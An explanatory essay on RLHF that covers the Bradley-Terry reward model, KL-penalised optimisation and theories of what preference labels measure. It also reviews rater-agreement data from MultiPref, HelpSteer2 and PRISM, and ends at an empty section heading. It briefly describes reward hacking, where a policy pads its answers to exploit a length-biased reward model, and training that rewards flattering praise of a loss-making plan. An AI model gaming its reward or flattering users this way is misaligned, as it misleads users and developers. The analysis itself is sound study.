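# What preference labels and reward models are meant to measure

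## How does a preference label become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. Developers gather many thousands of these records and use them to fit a second model that gives any response a single score. They then adjust the language model until it tends to produce responses that score highly. OpenAI said it used this method to train ChatGPT when it announced the model in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have also used versions of it.

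The person who judges responses is a rater, and the recorded judgement is a preference label. The model that scores responses is a reward model. The language model being trained is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action. The target is whatever the labels and scores are supposed to measure. There is no agreement on what that is. A label might measure a quality of the response, the rater's inclination, or the judgement the rater would reach after careful thought. The process that turns labels into rewards is the same in every case.

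Developers use comparisons when they cannot write down what they want. The usual reason, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still choose confidently between two responses. In *Lecture 8* from the course accompanying his textbook, Lambert asks students which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a question whose answer no program can check.

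### One comparison, followed through

The policy must be able to answer questions before raters can label its responses. Pretraining on web text yields a model that continues whatever text it receives, so developers first fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, whose recipe OpenAI published in 2022, this step used about 10,000 examples. OpenAI then trained the reward model on labeled responses to about 33,000 prompts and used about 31,000 prompts in the final round of training, by Lambert's account.

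Suppose a user's prompt says they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The policy produces two responses (the pair comes from Lambert's book). One briskly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other first acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and one or two points to get across. A rater reads both and picks the warmer one.

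Raters can often record more than which response they prefer. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models, allows ties, and Lambert notes that such design choices change the data. Developers usually discard most of this detail and keep only which response the rater chose and which the rater rejected. Meta kept some of it for Llama 2, requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger. The label is the same whether the rater in the example liked the kindness, found the advice more practical, or simply favoured the longer text.

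The reward model is a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, with a small added layer. It takes a prompt and a response together as input, and the added layer turns the model's internal state at the end of that text into a single score. Suppose that, partway through fitting, the warm response scores 1.2 and the brisk one 0.2. To judge these scores, developers need a formula that connects them to the rater's choice.

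### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual formula dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each item in a comparison has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models use the same formula with each strength written as e raised to the power of a score, which lets scores take any value, negative ones included. The probability then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

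P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

For scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Fitting works through a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

The model had given the warm response a probability of 0.73, and the rater chose it, so the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the brisk one, the loss would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the labels. Each label pushes on the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected response, which is 0.27 if the rater chose the warm response and 0.73 if the rater chose the brisk one. A label therefore moves the scores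 more when the model had given the rater's choice a low probability.

If 73 out of 100 raters preferred the warm response, the average loss on that pair would be lowest at a reward gap of about 1, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27. The calculation is the same whether the other 27 raters were careless or wanted something different. The gap therefore measures how predictable the choice is, which may not match how much better the response is. Correcting a typo that everybody notices can produce a wider gap than a large improvement that raters disagree about.

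The formula does not determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.2, but the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. Zhao proves that adding any amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt, even a different amount for each prompt, leaves every preference probability unchanged, because the added amount cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Labels of this kind therefore fix only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. The zero point is arbitrary, and Zhao concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A score of 2 does not mean that a response is good, or that it is better than a response to another prompt with a score of 1. Winning a comparison does not show that a response is good either, because, as Lambert points out, the responses on offer may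 all have been wrong.

### From scores to a trained policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which does not change the policy. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, developers typically draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring ones.

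The arbitrary zero can cause problems when scores are compared across prompts, but not when they are compared only within the same prompt. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each, from which a developer wants to choose five responses for fine-tuning. The developer could take the best response to each prompt, or the five highest-scoring responses overall, which would include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt would put all four of its responses in the top five, even though no comparison label could contradict that change.

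Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, over many rounds. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The trouble is that raters only ever judged a limited range of text, and outside that range the reward model's scores are extrapolation. A policy under pressure to score well can wander there. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

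objective = average score − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes movement away from the starting model. Zhao derives the policy that does best on this objective. Its probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so the arbitrary zero is harmless here too.

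Suppose the starting model wrote only the two responses about the presentation, each half the time. With β at 1, the best policy gives the warm response 73% of the time, which matches the rater's probability of choosing it. With β at 0.1, the odds in favor of the warm response rise to e^10, or about 22,000 to one, so a moderate majority among raters becomes near-certainty in the policy. Real training only approximates this result, since nobody can list every possible response, but a smaller penalty still amplifies differences in score.

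Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this result to train a policy without a separate reward model. Because scores determine the best policy, the change in a policy's probabilities from the starting model implies a set of score differences. Developers put those differences into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the labels.

### Preference labels in 2026

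Preference labels are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on training with erroneous rewards, lists human feedback alongside verifiable rewards and rubric rewards. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Rubric rewards come from a language model that grades a response against written criteria. Many training recipes combine several sources. DeepSeek did the large-scale reinforcement learning for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on reasoning problems, and in the final stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. According to Lambert, preference labels mainly contribute style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

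Language models also make comparisons in place of human raters. Lambert estimates that a human label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. AI labels have not displaced human ones, though, and outsiders do not know the mix used for the latest models. Selling evaluations based on human comparisons has also become a business. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of launching a paid testing service for companies.

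Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI labels is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. By this rule, AI labels can be consistent and still mislead.

### Consistent but wrong

In measurement theory, reliability is how far repeated measurements agree with each other, and construct validity is how far a measurement captures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that reads four kilograms too high every morning is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

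A constant error would be harmless in a reward model because it cancels in every comparison. An error that varies between the things compared can change their ranking. For example, a scale that added a kilogram for every ten centimetres of the user's height would give the same reading each morning, but it could rank a tall, light person above a short, heavier one. Raters who always favour longer responses would introduce a similar error if their labels were meant to measure accuracy. They would still agree with one another, and a reward model fitted to their labels would still predict their choices well.

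Developers commonly test a reward model by checking how often it scores the rater's preferred response higher on pairs held out from training. A model that had learned raters' preference for longer responses would pass this test. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it measures how well the model predicts labels, which are only a stand-in for what the developers want. Poor reliability limits validity, because measurements that vary at random cannot track anything closely, but good reliability does not ensure validity.

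A policy optimised against a reward model can score high without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. In Zhao's example, raters prefer detailed answers because the terse ones they saw left out important qualifications. Length therefore helps predict their choices, the reward model comes to rely on it, and the policy then pads its answers until they are less useful than before. We can call this hacking only if we specify what the reward was meant to measure, and the fitting procedure does not specify that.

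*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces part of the difficulty to the method's origins in several fields. Its optimisation tools come from control theory, where engineers can usually say what success is, and the word "reward" comes from experiments on animal behaviour. Philosophers and economists have long studied preferences and have disputed whether anyone can measure them at all. The paper chooses the name "reward model" because it describes the score as something developers optimise, not as an accurate picture of human values.

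In the presentation example, the raters could have answered a different question about the same two responses, such as which one a nervous friend would rather receive or which one sounds more professional. The same formula would turn each set of answers into a score for each response. If 73 of 100 raters picked the warm response for each question, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be about 1 every time, and no one could tell from the scores which question the raters had answered.

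## What could a preference label be measuring?

To know what a reward model's scores measure, we have to look at what influenced the raters' choices and what the developers wanted the raters to respond to.

Suppose a user asks a language model for an opinion on their business plan for a monthly subscription box of baked goods. Each box sells for $30, but a table in the plan puts ingredients, packaging and delivery at $34, so the business would lose $4 on every box, and more customers would increase the loss. One response praises the idea and suggests ways to attract subscribers, while the other points out the loss. A rater with many comparisons left to do skims both responses, doesn't look at the table, and picks the one that praises the idea.

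Whether that label is a mistake depends on what labels are supposed to measure. They could be meant to measure a quality of the response, a tendency of the rater, the judgement the rater would reach on reflection, or how well the response meets the standards of an assistant's job. The label may also have measured nothing that existed before the rater was asked.

### A quality of the response

On the quality account, responses differ in some property, such as helpfulness, and raters detect it imperfectly. The label favoring the praise is then a measurement error, because the warning would have helped the user more.

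The method behind this account comes from Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, who worked out in 1927 how to build a scale from comparisons. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he first required the experimenter to specify the attribute people would judge, such as the heaviness of metal cylinders or the excellence of handwriting. The excellence an observer perceives in a handwriting sample fluctuates from one look to the next, and sample A wins a comparison whenever it seems better at that moment. These fluctuations often reverse the order of two samples that are close in excellence but rarely do so when they are far apart, so the share of wins shows how far apart they are.

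In Thurstone's simplest case, perceptions of every sample fluctuate independently and by the same amount. Then:

distance between A and B = 1.414 × z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to its left equals A's share of wins. If A wins 73% of the time, z is 0.61 and the distance is 0.87, in units of the fluctuation for a single sample. The Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 1 for the same share because it assumes a slightly different shape for the fluctuations and uses a different unit.

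Thurstone stated the law for one observer who judges the same pair many times. To pool single judgements from many people, he also had to assume that the judges do not divide into groups biased for and against a certain feature of the samples. Raters who enjoy encouragement and raters who distrust it would form two such groups.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper, describes a common abstraction in which each pair of responses has a fixed probability of a given preference, and individual raters scatter around it. If this assumption holds, disagreement is noise and more labels remove it. Suppose each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time. A majority of 25 raters will then be right about 98% of the time. But if haste lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time, and adding raters will lower that further.

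To measure helpfulness, preference labels must meet the two conditions that *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets for a valid test: the attribute exists, and variation in the attribute causes variation in the results. Correlation is not enough. If raters simply choose the longer response, their labels may correlate with thoroughness without measuring it. Noise, however, does not disqualify a test. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, holds that validity is not a matter of degree and that unreliability has no direct bearing on it, contrary to the usual view that poor reliability limits validity.

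Some people in the field define validity more broadly. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick included the social consequences of using a score. By that definition, a developer checking the validity of preference labels would also have to ask how a model trained on those labels affects people with bad business plans.

The causal condition suggests a test of the quality account. A researcher could add an accurate sentence about the $4 loss to the response that praises the plan and see whether raters choose it more often. If they did not, that kind of helpfulness would not be what drives their choices. Thurstone's method also provides a check. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, a single scale implies that A beats C about 89% of the time. A very different result would suggest that no single scale underlies the choices. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone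 valued such checks because he regarded the unit of measurement itself as "frankly subjective". Passing the check would not identify the property being measured, since raters who consistently prefer flattery could also pass.

A deeper problem is that "helpfulness" may not be a single property. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The warning is more informative, the praise is more supportive, and a rater who had missed the loss might find the marketing tips more actionable. If there is no single attribute, the labels fail the first condition for validity. Thurstone's work gives the quality account little support here. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct", and wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws*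 that his law supplies no objective criterion for whether any one judgement is correct.

A defender of the view that preference labels are noisy measurements can argue that they measure narrower properties than general helpfulness. For example, whether a response catches the $4 loss does not depend on raters' opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think this view is reasonable when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They expect many comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse responses to meet those conditions.

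### A tendency of the rater

On the disposition account, a label records what the rater tends to favour under the conditions of the task. The label for the praise is therefore correct if the same rater, in the same hurry, would usually choose praise, regardless of the loss on each box.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that "preference" can mean: a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for that option, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. A rater could like and choose a response that offers praise while judging that one that gives a warning is better.

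Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. Behaviourists hold that talk of preferences only redescribes what people do. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are real mental states, as real as the electrons that physicists cannot see directly. The dispute affects how a label could be wrong. If a preference is just a pattern of choices, the labeller's choice is part of that pattern, and only a slip such as a misplaced click could make the label false. But if a preference is a mental state that causes choices, haste or distraction could also lead the labeller to choose a response they don't prefer.

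Guala (2012) argues in *Are preferences for real?* that under behaviourism, preferences can no longer explain why people act. "The rater chose the praise because they preferred it" would say nothing more than "the rater chose the praise". In a later paper, *Preferences*, Guala rejects both readings and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different underlying causes. A wine glass and a dry biscuit, for example, are both fragile, but for different physical reasons. Two raters could share a tendency to pick the praise, one because praise is pleasant and the other because they believe the plan is sound. The second rater would switch after reading the cost table.

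On this account, disagreement between raters doesn't need to be corrected. If 73 of 100 raters choose the praise and 27 choose the warning, the labels show how the group divides, and neither side has made an error. A single label can still be atypical of the rater, as when someone who would choose the warning nine times in ten picks the praise. Labels that changed with irrelevant details would be evidence against the account. If a rater always picked the response on the left, for example, the layout would explain the labels better than anything the rater favours in a response.

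But one could always call that a disposition to choose the left-hand response, and then it is hard to see how any label could fail. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh find the same problem in classical test theory, the traditional statistics of test scores. A person's "true score" on a test is their expected average score over repeated testing. If intelligence is simply the true score on an IQ test, the test measures intelligence by definition. By the same reasoning, every test perfectly measures its own true score, and each test defines a new attribute. A rating task that allows thirty seconds would perfectly measure thirty-second preferences, and one that allows ten minutes would perfectly measure ten-minute preferences, so a developer who distrusted the thirty-second labels could not say what was wrong with them.

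The account becomes testable if the disposition is tied to choices made outside the task. For example, a company might want to know which response its customers would pick, and the raters' labels would then be predictions that could turn out wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that OpenAI described its training of InstructGPT in similar terms, as aligning the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people". But if the customers are also in a hurry, the baker still gets flattery. Whether developers should defer to such preferences depends partly on whether raters stand in for the developers, supply evidence or hold some authority of their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes these three roles.

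### The judgement the rater would reach

On the considered-judgement account, a label also measures what the rater is disposed to favour, but under better conditions than the task provides. A label favouring the praise is correct only if the rater would still choose the praise after reading the cost table and thinking about what the user needs. Most raters probably would not. But a rater who knew about the loss and still believed that a beginner needs encouragement first would have labelled the pair correctly, even if the warning was more useful.

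John Rawls gave the idea of a considered judgement its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). To decide which moral judgements a theory of justice should be checked against, he set aside those that people make with little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The considered judgements that remain are made in conditions where the common excuses for a mistake do not apply. Haste is an excuse of the same kind. Rawls thought that even considered judgements could be revised. People would adjust their judgements and their general principles to each other until the two fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

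The philosopher David Lewis defined value in a similar way. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he argues that something is a value exactly when people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Applied to labels, his definition makes one response better than another exactly when raters would be disposed to prefer it under ideal conditions. Lewis analyses value in terms of people's attitudes, but people can still be wrong about value, because their current attitudes may differ from the ones they would have under ideal conditions. A rater can therefore err by making a hurried choice that differs from the one they would make on reflection.

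Lewis also listed questions that the bare definition leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. A developer would have to answer both. It is not obvious whether the rater should have ten minutes or an afternoon with the plan, or whether talking to an accountant would improve the rater's judgement or replace it with the accountant's.

Raters sometimes disagree because one noticed the table and another did not, and more time would remove that disagreement. Other disagreements would remain, since raters who all knew about the loss could still differ over how gently to break the news. If extra time and information did not change the labels, the account would add nothing to a plain record of what raters favour. If a rater's judgement after reflection depended on which argument they happened to read first, there would be no settled judgement for the label to match.

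Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the failure to converge a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. It can arise within one person as well as between people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI system could aim at what people would want if they were better informed, but they distinguish learning from genuine changes in values. A rater who discovers the $4 loss has become better informed, while someone whose wants have adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment has changed what they want without becoming better informed. If months of flattering conversations taught a rater to value flattery, reflection might not restore their old standard. Lewis conceded a related problem, that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed.

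Where raters do not converge, the account can make the target relative to each person or group and record the split. It also does not require perfect conditions. Rawls's conditions are ordinary, and a developer can approach them by showing the rater the cost table and allowing ten minutes. If most raters then switched from the praise to the warning and few switched back, the direction of the original error would be clear, even if nobody could say where unlimited reflection would end. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest including this in models of choice by treating people as sensible users of limited time and attention. A decision made after long thought would then count for more than a snap decision.

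### A standard for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters typically compare things by how good each is as an example of its kind, much as a wine judge who dislikes sweet wine can still pick out the best dessert wine. They call these comparisons "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements and cite as evidence the questions that developers ask raters. In an early experiment with simulated robots, developers asked how well a robot achieved its goal. For InstructGPT, they asked how well a response followed the instructions. Neither question is about what the rater would like to receive as a user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn an approximation of a standard from the labels, and that developers misdescribe their own methods when they speak of aligning models with human preferences.

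On this role-standard account, the label for the praise is wrong if a good assistant, asked about a business plan, should point out that it loses money. It doesn't matter what the rater enjoys or would enjoy after reflection. The standard differs from a property such as weight because people set it and can revise it. The same praise might be a good response if the user had asked the model to play a gushing investor in a role-playing game.

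Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch the standard for a general-purpose assistant. The assistant should not presume to know what a person wants. It should help people make hard choices with good information, without choosing for them. It should also respect the values behind a request and refuse to harm others. An assistant that met this standard would tell the baker about the loss but would not have to tell them to abandon the business.

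A rater can go wrong here by missing the table. A rater can also see the table, recognise that the warning is better advice, and still choose the praise because it is nicer to read. On the disposition account, that second rater may have made no mistake. Disagreement between raters may reflect either error, or raters may have understood the standard differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if raters read "helpful" in different ways, developers should fix the question before trying to model each rater's values. Asking the same rater again would not expose the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

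A majority can also be wrong about a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters overlook demeaning remarks about a minority, a model trained on their pooled labels will overlook them too. They also imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, which would be good evidence that they would enjoy it but would not settle whether the model ought to write them.

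Researchers could test the account by asking one group of raters which response they would rather receive and another group which response is better advice from a professional assistant. Each pair should contain one response that is more pleasant and one that is sounder, like the business-plan pair. If both groups gave the same answers, the raters would probably not be applying a separate standard for the role.

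Raters asked to apply a standard may not base their answers on it, and the standard itself may be vague. An instruction to prefer the more helpful response, for example, does not specify how blunt to be with a nervous beginner. If raters fill that gap with their own tastes, the role-standard account no longer differs from the disposition account in exactly the cases that need guidance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to have a complete standard, and they want the people affected to negotiate one. Even an incomplete standard can be clear in some cases, and hardly anyone would defend a business adviser who overlooked a loss on every sale. Where the wording is vague, people can add to it and argue about it openly, which is harder to do with a rater's private taste.

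### Nothing that existed before the question

The rater may never have thought about how an assistant should treat a beginner's business plan. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research on surveys and choice to distinguish two possible results. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view and responds because the task demands it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms while answering, based on whatever stands out. The same rater might choose the response with warmer praise after reading several curt ones, but check the plan's costs after doing several arithmetic problems.

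Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences, which carry some information about what the rater cares about, from non-attitudes, which carry none. They acknowledge that the two overlap and use the content being rated to tell them apart. If a rater's scores for a routine greeting vary widely, that suggests a non-attitude, because a greeting gives the rater so little to have a view about. Similar variation for a business plan would suggest a constructed preference, because there are several reasonable ways to judge the responses.

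Lambert and colleagues write that RLHF assumes, among other things, that human preferences exist, and they report that some behavioural economists reject this assumption. For those economists, "preference" may be only a convenient term for a mixture of psychological leanings, perceived norms, duties and legal constraints.

The quality account is compatible with much of this. Someone who lifts two of Thurstone's cylinders for the first time has no prior opinion about which is heavier, but can still find out. Similarly, raters can notice that $34 is more than $30 without having a stored preference about business advice. The role-standard account is compatible for a similar reason, provided the standard exists before the rater applies it.

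A weaker form of the disposition account still holds, because a rater can tend to construct one preference more often than another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who chooses one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they say a model should not learn variation that depends on the wording of the question or the order of the responses.

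Considered judgement is more vulnerable to the objection that raters make up their answers. If they make up hurried answers on the spot, they may make up reflective answers too, only more slowly. Ten minutes with the cost table would then create a judgement instead of revealing an existing one. A defender can reply that Lewis's definition requires only a disposition to judge a certain way under the right conditions, not a verdict the rater already holds. This reply works if the rater reaches the same verdict when the plan is presented in different but fair ways.

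Ghafouri and colleagues name four signs of a genuine preference, and a single click on the praise can't show any of them. A genuine preference lasts over time, stays the same when the wording changes, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what they actually choose.

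## Do labels track a single property such as helpfulness?

Researchers can test the quality account on existing datasets. If labels are noisy readings of one property, raters who judge the same pair should agree more often than chance, and most often when one response is far better than the other. Their disagreements should look like mistakes rather than differences in taste.

### How often raters agree

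Several early papers report how often two people chose the same response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers and hired raters picked the best of four texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people chose between two summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, covers a much broader range of requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares the choices of Anthropic's researchers with those of its crowdworkers. Two people choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two, so the last column rescales each figure to make chance 0% and perfect agreement 100%.

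| Source | Who was compared | Agreement | Chance | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other | 60% | 25% | 47% |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with hired raters | 38% (sentiment), 46% (summaries) | 25% | 17%, 28% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 72% | 50% | 44% |
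| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with researchers | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 50% | 26% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Raters with each other | 73% | 50% | 45% |

Raters clearly respond to something in common, but most of these agreement rates are less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Screening raters did not obviously increase agreement. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other less often than a second group hired without a screening test, who agreed 77% of the time.

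Random error could produce numbers like these. If everyone judging the summaries picked the better one independently and with the same probability, 72% agreement would imply that each person is right about 83% of the time, because two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. The majority choice of three raters would then be right 92% of the time and would match a researcher's choice about 78% of the time. When OpenAI pooled three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, very close to the prediction. Agreement between researchers also ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, as Thurstone's law would suggest. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

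MultiPref, a later public dataset, fits the quality account less well. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, though ties were allowed, so some of these differences may be between a tie and a preference. Experts and crowdworkers disagreed on 48% of pairs when the two models were closely matched and 51% when they were furthest apart. Under the quality account, disagreement should have fallen as the gap widened. This test is rough because it sorts pairs by the models' average quality, and the weaker model will sometimes have written the better response.

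Even excellent agreement between raters would not show that labels measure helpfulness. The calculation about the summaries works equally well if we replace "the better summary" with "the longer summary". Raters can also learn to agree, as they did for *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset. They judged whether answers to questions were harmful, and over two months of training and discussion their agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Part of the gain came when the researchers replaced criteria they had found too simple. The new criteria may well have been better, but raters could have learned to apply bad ones just as uniformly. For the same reason, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it.

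### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of responses on which raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 is an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Agreement, measured with weighted kappa, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favoured opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference.

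The researchers then read a sample of the pairs on which raters disagreed and recorded what seemed to have caused each disagreement, allowing several causes per pair. They listed length as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one pair, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of cases, and requests that could reasonably mean two things in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which a rater might miss, accounted for only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. However, the researchers judged the causes themselves, and when three of them classified the same pairs they agreed only moderately, with kappas just under 0.6.

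Two raters who disagree about the necklace answers may want different things, or they may read "helpful" differently, as informative, supportive or actionable. Psychologists use the term measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that averages across such groups are misleading. For example, suppose three raters, one for each meaning, rank three responses to the baker with the loss-making subscription box. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are therefore identical, although none of the raters thinks the responses are equally good.

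Repeating a question would not reveal whether raters interpret it differently, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters what they took the criterion to mean, or borrowing a method from educational testing called differential item functioning. Test designers match people from different groups on the trait they want to measure, then look for questions that the groups still answer differently. A developer could match raters on how they label most pairs, then look for pairs on which they still disagree. If raters were interpreting the question differently, the developer could ask about each attribute separately.

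### The PRISM dataset

To learn what raters respond to, researchers need to know both what people say they want and how they rate actual responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including UK and US samples chosen to resemble the census. Participants first used sliders to rate how important it was to them that a language model be factual, safe, creative and so on. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers scattered across the scale.

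Each participant then held up to about six conversations, some on any subject, some about their values and some about a controversial topic. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which gave a score from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants rated the best first answer on the same attributes as in the survey and said how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. Their reasons for choosing an answer correlated only weakly with the priorities they had given in the survey.

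PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, so its ratings show what people reward without instructions. It also told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings. Every participant wrote their own prompts, so no two people rated the same response, and nobody can calculate agreement between raters.

### What PRISM participants rewarded

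Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 participants. They compared only answers to the same message from the same person, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. They measured twelve features of each answer. Seven were text proxies for the attributes in the survey. For example, they counted numbers and names per hundred words as a proxy for factuality, and measured how close the answer's meaning was to the prompt as a proxy for helpfulness. The other five, including length and formatting, were not in the survey.

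Length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, other features being equal. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, while refusal and disclaimer language lowered the score by 2.1. Among the text proxies, relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points and coherence 1.6, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference. Together, the five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies.

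The preference for longer answers could be a bias, or the longer answers could really have been better. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to that perception. The typical answer was 57 words long, so another sentence may well have added information the reader wanted. Chen and colleagues did not check the answers for accuracy, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

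They also asked whether people reward the attributes they say they value. Participants who gave an attribute more priority rewarded its text proxy no more than others did, with an average effect of 0.00 rating points. The researchers then replaced the proxies with a profile of each model, based on how other participants had judged its answers for factuality, creativity and other attributes. Priorities did match ratings on this measure, with an average effect of 0.85 points. For instance, people who cared more about factuality gave relatively higher scores to models that others found factual.

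This finding is evidence against labels tracking a single property. When Chen and colleagues mismatched priorities and profiles, for example by pairing a concern for safety with a model's reputation for creativity, the effect vanished, so ratings must carry some information about separate attributes. Yet models that scored well on one attribute generally scored well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. Good models may be good on every attribute, or a favourable overall impression may have influenced each rating. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because participants rated attributes only for the answer they liked best.

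People whose comments in earlier conversations asked for shorter answers rewarded length less in later ones. People's priorities among the seven abstract attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length.

### The same features in other datasets

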